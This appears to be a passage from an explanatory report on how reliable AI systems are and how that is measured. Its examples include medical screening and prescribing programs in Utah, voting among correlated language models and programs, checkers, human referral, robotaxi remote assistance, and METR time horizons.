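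Checking a cancer subtype separately takes far more data. If 5 percent of cancers are aggressive, a study needs 6,000 cancers to find 300 aggressive ones. At 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, that takes a million screens.

A new version can also improve on average without improving on the hard cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, which cut the share scored lower by about half. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the old version. Some of these cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan, so no program could have caught them all. But an average over both groups would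 have hidden the lack of progress on the cancers that radiologists most need help finding.

### Why 87 percent was enough for eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, usually without early symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects this damage in photographs of the eye without a doctor having to interpret them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

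*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested a program that detects diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity was 87 percent, or 0.9 of a nine, and its specificity was about 90 percent. That failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft part. But many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist, so the alternative was often no test at all. If half the patients would see a specialist who never misses anything, the program would find more disease than the specialist once 58 percent of patients used it.

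The disease also usually develops slowly, so the program has several chances to detect it. If misses were independent from year to year, it would miss the same patient three years in a row only 0.2 percent of the time, which is 2.7 nines. They probably aren't independent, since whatever made a patient's eye hard to read one year may still be there the next, but the damage also tends to become easier to see as it gets worse.

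IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competitors such as EyeArt. In July 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, proposed moving retinal AI and other diagnostic software to a new payment track in 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Language models that give medical advice

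A retinal program answers one narrow question, while a language model takes any question a patient can type and may answer it differently each time. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using scoring criteria that 262 physicians helped write. It reports an average score and, to capture variation between answers, a worst-of-k score, which counts only the worst of a model's k answers to each question.

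Like pass^k for agents, the worst-of-16 score shows how occasional failures add up over repeated runs. If each answer independently has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the worst of 16 will be dangerous 15 percent of the time. A patient who asks once faces the 1 percent risk, but the worst-of-16 score is closer to what a clinic would see if 16 patients asked the same question. OpenAI reported that o3, now an old model, scored 60 percent on average, and that its worst-of-16 score was more than twice that of the even older GPT-4o. The score combines points for many qualities of an answer, so it doesn't translate directly into a rate of dangerous advice.

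Even an accurate medical model may not help a patient who asks the wrong question or misreads the reply. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave invented medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. On their own, language models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35 percent, no better than people without them, so most of the models' reliability was lost in the interaction with users.

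Results were better where the user was a clinician. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya, where a language model checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Those gains are worthwhile for a busy clinic, but each is less than a tenth of a nine. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study.

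### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act on its own. Around the start of 2026, it began a pilot in which a program from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signaled that it won't intervene.

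The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's prescription renewal program works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The program checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies, recent lab tests and other medicines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

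The list of about 190 drugs nevertheless included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Any of these can kill a patient whose condition has changed. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list but does not name them.

In October 2026 Utah also approved a pilot by Nolla Health, whose program writes new prescriptions for eight acne treatments that patients put on their skin. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Both pilots reduce human review in stages:

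| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review every case before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians then review a monthly sample | 5 to 10% | At least 10% |
| Highest serious error rate still possible if they find none in the first two stages | 0.24% (2.6 nines) | 0.6% (2.2 nines) |

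For acne cream, two nines is probably plenty. For renewals, the break-even rate gives a rough idea of the reliability needed. Doctronic charges 39 dollars for a video visit and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, 4 dollars for a renewal, so a patient saves 35 dollars. If a death counts as a loss of 10 million dollars, the program breaks even at one death per 290,000 renewals, or 5.5 nines. The planned reviews can't demonstrate reliability near that level.

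That comparison is too harsh in one way, since most wrong renewals don't kill anyone. If one in a thousand did, the program would need only 2.5 nines of reliability against wrong renewals of any kind, which 1,250 flawless reviews would just about support. But nobody knows the actual fraction, and it must differ enormously between a blood thinner and a vitamin. The formula also leaves out patients harmed by running out of medicine while waiting for a doctor.

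Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The program referred the other 28 percent of requests to a physician, who considered 31 percent of these referrals overcautious.

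These figures can't show that errors are rare. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information that the program had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. According to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, the physicians disagreed with the program about as often as with each other. The program's accuracy is measured against their judgments, and judgments that are uncertain in several percent of cases can't reveal a mistake that happens once in 10,000.

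Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. With four mismatches, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 1.8 percent. Urgent care is also different work from renewing a prescription for a long-term illness. No number of cases could support co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim that the program is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

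The state is more cautious in its own status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About three months into the pilot, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analyzed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

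Many doctors object to the whole idea. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, and this was still the case seven months into the pilot. But Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. That practice is the fair comparison for the pilot, but the published results include no error rate for it.

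Nolla's agreement sets a stricter standard than Doctronic's for relaxing review. Holland & Knight report that Nolla's program must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures but sets no pass mark. Even meeting Nolla's standard would not show that the program rarely misses hard stops. If 10 of the first 100 patients are hard stops and the program catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

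### Harms too rare for a trial

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug can't rule out a deadly side effect that affects 1 in 2,000. Regulators approve the drug anyway if the benefits look large enough. They then collect reports of harm from doctors and patients, and study medical records to see whether those harms are more common among people who take the drug.

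The trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea in babies, were too small to confirm a rare harm. Five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been chance. The United States licensed the vaccine in 1998, and within a year doctors had reported 15 cases of the blockage. Health officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated, and the maker withdrew it in October 1999. Later studies put the risk at around 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs in more than 60,000 babies.

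In the United States, makers of medical devices, including AI, must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. But reporting works less well for a program that reads scans. Doctors noticed the problem with RotaShield because bowel blockages are unusual in babies and came soon after vaccination. If a program clears an X-ray with a faint nodule and the patient develops lung cancer two years later, doctors may never go back to the old image. MASAI could count such failures because it followed up every woman for interval cancers. A hospital that wants to know how often its program misses something needs the same kind of follow-up.

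The monthly samples in Utah have a similar weakness. If Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and one renewal each month was a fatal mistake, physicians who checked 10 percent of the renewals would see such a mistake only about once in ten months. The agreement requires the company to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a pharmacist or a family would first have to connect the death with the renewal.

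Unlike a pill, medical AI also changes after approval. The FDA lets a manufacturer file a predetermined change control plan, which describes what the company will change and how it will test each new version. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. However, the tests in the plan are still too small to detect rare harms, and after each update the old version's record is weaker evidence of how reliable the new one is.

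Utah has no such plan for Doctronic, although the state can demand changes or end the agreement at any time. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that companies may make significant changes to a tool with less scrutiny once it is in use. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. Those would be borderline cases that the program has so far left to a physician.

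## Building a dependable system from a less dependable model

Doctronic's program passes more than a quarter of its cases to a physician, so the service can make fewer mistakes than the AI inside it. Engineers have long built systems that fail less often than their parts by adding spare components, having components vote, checking outputs or handing doubtful cases to people. Each method can add several nines in theory, but the gain is usually smaller in practice because a component and its safeguard tend to fail in the same situations.

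### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose a car's braking computer fails once in 1,000 demands, and the maker adds a second one that can stop the car by itself. If the two fail independently, both fail on the same demand with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million, which adds three nines of reliability.

Now assume that 10 percent of each computer's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, such as a flooded cable duct or a bug in shared code. If f is the failure rate of one computer and β is the shared fraction, the pair fails with probability

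βf + ((1 − β)f)²

The first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million, so the second computer adds about one nine instead of three. A third or fourth computer with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term. However many computers the maker adds, the gain can't exceed −log10(β) nines, which is one nine at 10 percent and two at 1 percent. Separating the power supplies, sensors and software soon improves reliability more than adding another copy does.

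### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Identical copies of a program have identical bugs, so engineers have tried voting among versions written by separate teams. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the classic test of this idea. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify.

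The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.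 Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done.

AI coding agents have since made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents from five systems, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Over the next million cases, 27 of these programs never failed, but two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometric mistake. They used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them, and these differ when the points form an obtuse triangle.

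Ron and colleagues also tried every trio of programs and counted the cases in which at least two of the three were wrong. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single program to 131 for a trio, a gain of about half a nine. If the programs had failed independently, trios would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million, a gain of three nines. One program caused more than half of all the failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. Extra versions now cost very little, but a developer who could run the same million tests would do better to keep one of the 27 programs that passed them all.

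### Correlated mistakes in language models

Developers often ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that correctly answer a mislabeled question also count as making the same mistake.

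One way to express the overlap is as a number of effective votes. If k models vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent voters:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7 percent of the time and its best member 84.2 percent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement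 Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a different panel of ten models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent voters.

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. The paper also proves that a large panel can still be right almost every time if its members are always better than chance, because the correlation then only slows the improvement as the panel grows. The limit on reliability is the share of questions on which most members tend to be wrong together.

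Suppose every model makes the same mistake on 2 percent of questions, and each errs independently 5 percent of the time on the rest. One model has an error rate of 6.9 percent. Deciding by majority vote, a panel of three has an error rate of 2.7 percent and a panel of five has 2.1 percent, but no panel can get below 2 percent. Repeated votes from a single model have a similar limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

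A weak majority can also outvote a strong member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work far better when each vote settles one small step. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that language models had completed a 1,048,575-step task without a mistake. The task was a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution had managed only five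 or six disks reliably.

The system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. The model sees the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and then goes on to the next step. Let p be the chance that a single call is right. In the worst case, every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, and the right answer then wins with probability

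p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When errors are rare, the chance that a wrong answer wins the vote is about (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single call is right. Requiring a lead of k votes therefore multiplies the number of nines by k. If single calls fail once in 1,000, the system would complete all the steps about 35 percent of the time with a lead of two votes and about 99.9 percent of the time with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini.

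The small steps are essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each move right 99 percent of the time, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right. The system would then typically need tens of thousands of calls to get two matching correct answers. Separate calls also prevent the errors a model makes when it has to keep track of a long record of earlier moves.

The calculation assumes that repeated calls fail independently, but at first some of them didn't. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since the model tends to produce such answers when its reasoning has gone wrong. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many cases where the first two votes on a step were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. If the model's most common answer to even one of the million steps had been wrong, voting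 would probably have chosen that answer and ruined the whole task.

A single completed run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent. But the number of undecided steps also fell from round to round as the formula predicts, which is better evidence that the method works. It is harder to tell how many tasks are like this one. Each move has a single right answer, so the program that counts votes only has to look for exact matches. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Most real work has many acceptable answers at each step, and somebody first has to work out the steps.

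### Why repeated attempts bring diminishing returns

If a system can reliably check whether an answer is right, it can keep trying until it succeeds instead of taking a vote. How quickly the failure rate falls depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. Let q be the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. After k attempts, the overall failure rate is the average of (1 − q)^k across all problems.

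If q is 0.5 for every problem, ten attempts cut the failure rate to about 1 in 1,000, and each further nine takes three or four more attempts. If q is instead spread evenly across problems between 0 and 1, a single attempt still succeeds half the time, but the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Reaching three nines takes 999 attempts, and four nines takes 9,999. The system solves the easy problems early, so most later attempts go to problems it has little chance of solving.

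*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) models how repeated attempts reduce failures when problem difficulty has a heavy tail. For small q, the share of problems whose success probability per attempt is below q is proportional to q^β, and the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^−β. Each additional nine therefore requires 10^(1/β) times as many attempts, which is 10 times as many for β = 1 and 100 times as many for β = 0.5.

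Training can raise the exponent, making retries more effective, because a poorly trained system finds many problems hard that a better one would solve easily. The problems themselves limit how far the exponent can rise, so Levi recommends putting resources into training until it stops rising, and into extra attempts after that. Experiments on ambiguous image labels and school math problems showed the expected pattern, but the theory covers only a simple linear model with a perfect check. With an imperfect check, every retry on a hard problem is another chance for a wrong answer to get through.

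### A simple checker for a complex component

Checking an action is often much easier than choosing a good one. In a doer/checker design, a complex component, such as a neural network that plans a car's path, proposes each action. A much simpler program, the checker, tests the proposal against a few fixed rules. If a proposal breaks a rule, the checker blocks it and the car does something safe instead, such as braking to a stop.

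One such rule could require enough clear road to stop in. For a car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a, that distance is

vt + v²/(2a)

A car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs 43 meters to stop. A program that checks whether the car has that much room is short enough for engineers to examine line by line, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

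Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous once in 100,000 miles and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those proposals. The car then does something dangerous once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testing the whole car to that level would take 300 million miles. If the two parts fail independently, engineers can instead test them separately, using 300,000 miles for the planner and 3,000 blocked proposals for the checker, many of which they can stage on a track. They can also retrain the planner without verifying the checker again.

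The weak point is again the assumption that the two parts fail independently. The stopping rule works only if the checker knows how much of the road is clear. If 1 percent of dangerous proposals arise because neither part can see an obstacle, the car does something dangerous about once in 9 million miles, even if the rules are perfect. Giving the checker its own radar would help, but proving how much would take far too much testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli show this for separately written programs and argue that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace tests.

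A checker also needs something safe to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, since the crew could still land without them. Stopping is less safe for a car on a freeway, where a checker that brakes hard for no reason could cause a crash.

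### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Another safe choice is abstention, in which the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person. Let f be the system's error rate without referrals, c the share of its errors that it refers, r the share of all cases it refers and h the person's error rate on those cases. The combined error rate is

f(1 − c) + rh

Suppose the system would get 1 percent of cases wrong on its own. It refers 2 percent of all cases to a person, including 95 percent of those it would have got wrong, and the person errs once in 1,000 cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the system would have got 100 wrong, but it refers 95 of those and makes only five mistakes. The person handles 200 cases and makes 0.2 mistakes on average. The total is about 5 mistakes in 10,000 cases, or 3.3 nines instead of two, and people handle only 2 percent of the cases.

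| Share of errors the system refers | Human error rate on referred cases | Mistakes per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 15 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 |

A better reviewer would hardly improve the result in the first row, because nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones the reviewer never sees. The second row shows the result if the referred cases are also hard for people, which seems likely.

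Catching 95 percent of errors, as the system in the example does, is very demanding. Of the 200 cases it refers, 95 are real errors, and the other 105 are only about 1 percent of the cases it would get right. Such a system would score at least 0.94 on the Princeton group's measure of how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance. The best agent in that study scored 0.75.

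Disagreement between models is not a reliable warning of error either. If Kohli's panel had answered only when all nine models agreed, it would have passed 68 percent of its cases to a person and still got 9 percent of the rest wrong. If the models had erred independently, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies use abstention every day. When a car is unsure what to do, it contacts a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a way around the problem. In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that robotaxis are not yet viable without these assistants, except under very restricted conditions. He thinks that by relying on them, the industry is effectively admitting that it can't train its cars for every rare situation.

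Koopman says the companies' chief executives play down remote assistance by presenting it as optional advice, like phoning a friend. He considers it essential to safety, because if a car can't determine whether a light is red and an assistant wrongly tells it the light is green, the car has no way to detect the mistake. In January 2026, an assistant made a similar mistake when it wrongly cleared a Waymo to proceed at a school bus.

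He sets out four conditions for remote assistance to work:

- The car has to know when to ask. Koopman thinks this problem is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live picture may not show whether a person lying on the road tripped or was hit by the car.
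- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. It can take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and company rules may forbid moving the car remotely.
- The assistant has to make very few dangerous mistakes, which takes training and monitoring.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, assistance would work in 96 percent of cases, or 1.4 nines. Time is the hardest limit to get around. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 440 feet in ten seconds, so it has to handle sudden dangers, such as a child running into the road, by itself. An assistant can help when the car can stop and wait, as at a confusing roadblock.

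The assistants also have to be few enough for the service to make money. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, an average of 25 assistants are busy, so 40 on duty would usually be enough. But if a power cut makes 1,000 cars ask at once, the last car waits about 25 minutes, even if each request still takes only a minute. Staffing based on average demand fails in such cases because a single cause makes many cars need help at the same time. Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for these surges, including those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes that they have not yet experienced.

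### Keeping out of difficult situations

A developer can also lower the failure rate by restricting the operating domain to exclude situations the system handles badly. A robotaxi company can avoid snow and freeways, and Doctronic's program can renew a prescription but not start one. These restrictions can make the system much safer without making it more capable.

Suppose a car has one serious failure per million miles over nine-tenths of its driving and ten per million over the rest. Its average is 1.9 per million. If the company avoids the difficult tenth, the rate falls to 1, so the car gains 0.3 of a nine but gives up a tenth of its mileage. Limiting where the car drives also leaves less to learn. If the remaining roads present half as many types of situation, all equally common, each additional nine takes half as many training examples. A shuttle that follows one fixed route may meet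 so few types that its developers can cover nearly all of them.

The car still has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, which is as hard as detecting when it needs help. For example, heavy rain can start halfway through a trip, and a car that isn't allowed to drive in it has to detect the rain and find somewhere safe to stop.

Expansion brings back the situations that the restriction removed. If the company with one failure per million miles starts driving on a new type of road, its cars might fail 100 times as often there. With 10 percent of its mileage on those roads, its overall rate would rise to 10.9 failures per million miles, a loss of about one nine. With 1 percent, the rate would roughly double. Starting with few miles on the new roads limits the harm, but it also slows the collection of evidence about them.

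The old record provides little evidence about safety on those roads, so the company has to start counting again. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, 5 percent of them on the new roads, covers 200,000 miles there each week. The company would need 15 weeks without a serious failure to show that such failures occur there less than once per million miles, and about 26 years without a death to show that the death rate there is no higher than the national average for human drivers.

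## How a reliability threshold lengthens the passage through human skill

People can use a system sooner if they restrict where it works. For the rest of the work, they have to wait until it is reliable enough. The time AI takes to get from the level of a weak human worker to that of an expert therefore depends on the success rate people demand. An agent may take years to go from completing an expert's task half the time to completing it 99 times in 100.

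If a system's failure rate falls tenfold every T years, the wait for it to fall from f0 to the required rate f* is

T × log10(f0/f*)

The logarithm is the number of nines still needed. If each nine takes two years, going from 90 to 99.9 percent success takes four years, and so does going from 99 to 99.99 percent.

Progress that forms a straight line on a chart of nines flattens out on a chart of accuracy. Suppose a system starts at 50 percent accuracy and needs 99.99 percent. It reaches 90 percent after 1.4 years, 99 percent after 3.4 years and 99.99 percent after 7.4 years. Accuracy rises by 49 points in the first 3.4 years and by less than one point in the next four, so progress seems to have stopped. At 99 percent, someone watching accuracy might think the system was almost there, even though more than half of the wait remained.

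### Karpathy's rough pace

Karpathy recalls that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, so T is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, a car with one nine at its first demonstration would need another 8 to 12 years to reach six nines.

The timing of driverless taxis is weak evidence for Karpathy's estimate. They spread to several American cities in roughly 2022 to 2026, which is 8 to 12 years after his perfect ride in an early Waymo car in 2014. But he was guessing when he gave Patel the estimate, and he didn't say whether the nines were per mile or per trip. Six nines per ten-mile trip is one nine harder than six nines per mile, which adds about two years. One perfect ride also doesn't show that a car has its first nine, because a car that failed on half its rides would still give a perfect one half the time.

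### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's time horizons give a measured pace for AI agents. An agent has a shorter horizon at 80 percent success than at 50 percent, and because horizons grow exponentially, the gap translates into a delay:

lag = doubling time × log2(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success on the original set of tasks. METR's figure for 80 percent success was 27 minutes. The two figures are 3.4 doublings apart, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months. The constant-hazard model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, predicts a gap of only 1.6 doublings, or six and a half months.

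Newer readings mostly show a smaller gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes these horizons from METR's data file, and the last two columns follow from them:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap in doublings | Lag at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 2.6 | 10 months |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 2.4 | 10 months |
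| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.4 | 13 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.1 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 2.7 | 11 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.5 | 10 months |

The models' release dates roughly match these lags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of one hour. GPT-5.2, released ten months later, is the first model in the table with an 80 percent horizon of more than an hour.

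The gap between Opus 4.5's 50 and 80 percent horizons fell from 3.4 doublings to 2.6 after METR added tasks and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, although the model hadn't changed. Other choices in the analysis matter just as much, because METR fits one curve to all of a model's results and reads both horizons from the points where the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

Agents occasionally fail very short tasks, and the curve flattens to fit those failures, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. That would cut the lag from 13 months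 to less than nine.

Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the true length. A rough correction for this puts Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 16 minutes for 80 percent. That gap of 2.6 doublings is close to the gaps for the other models. But the correction extrapolates from data with extra noise to data with none, and METR is very unsure of the result.

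A larger dispute is over which tasks the 80 percent refers to. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for an AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but at 48 seconds for tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower the success rate. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

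The random-pick definition is more useful to someone who gives an agent whatever work comes in. METR researchers replied that their method is already closer to that definition. A statistician who works with METR also used it, and his 80 percent horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the reanalysis got much shorter horizons because it included tasks whose length someone had only estimated, which makes difficulty seem to vary more. Ten months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag at 80 percent, but it could easily be off by half a year.

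Requiring several successes in a row causes a similar delay. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that tasks an agent has an even chance of completing four times out of four are about 2.4 times shorter than tasks it has an even chance of completing in a single attempt. That difference amounts to a lag of five months. If every run were independent and had the same constant hazard, the tasks would be four times shorter and the lag would be eight months.

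### Beyond 80 percent

For stricter success rates, the lag depends on the shape of the curve. METR's curve gives the horizon at success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table below compares it with the constant hazard and with the Weibull curve that Ord later preferred. METR's curve and the Weibull are both set to give an 80 percent horizon six times shorter than the 50 percent one, as Opus 4.5 has in the newer data.

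| Success rate required | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 16 months | 17 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 34 months | 39 months |
| 99.9% | 38 months | 52 months | 60 months |

Past 99 percent, each nine takes 13 months with a constant hazard, 17 with METR's curve and 21 with the Weibull. The Weibull figure is just inside Karpathy's range of 20 to 30 months, though this is probably a coincidence. In 2025, Ord calculated lags of about four years for 99 percent and six for 99.9 percent, assuming that horizons doubled every seven months. His gap in doublings was the same as in the constant-hazard column, so the lags in that column are shorter only because it assumes faster doubling.

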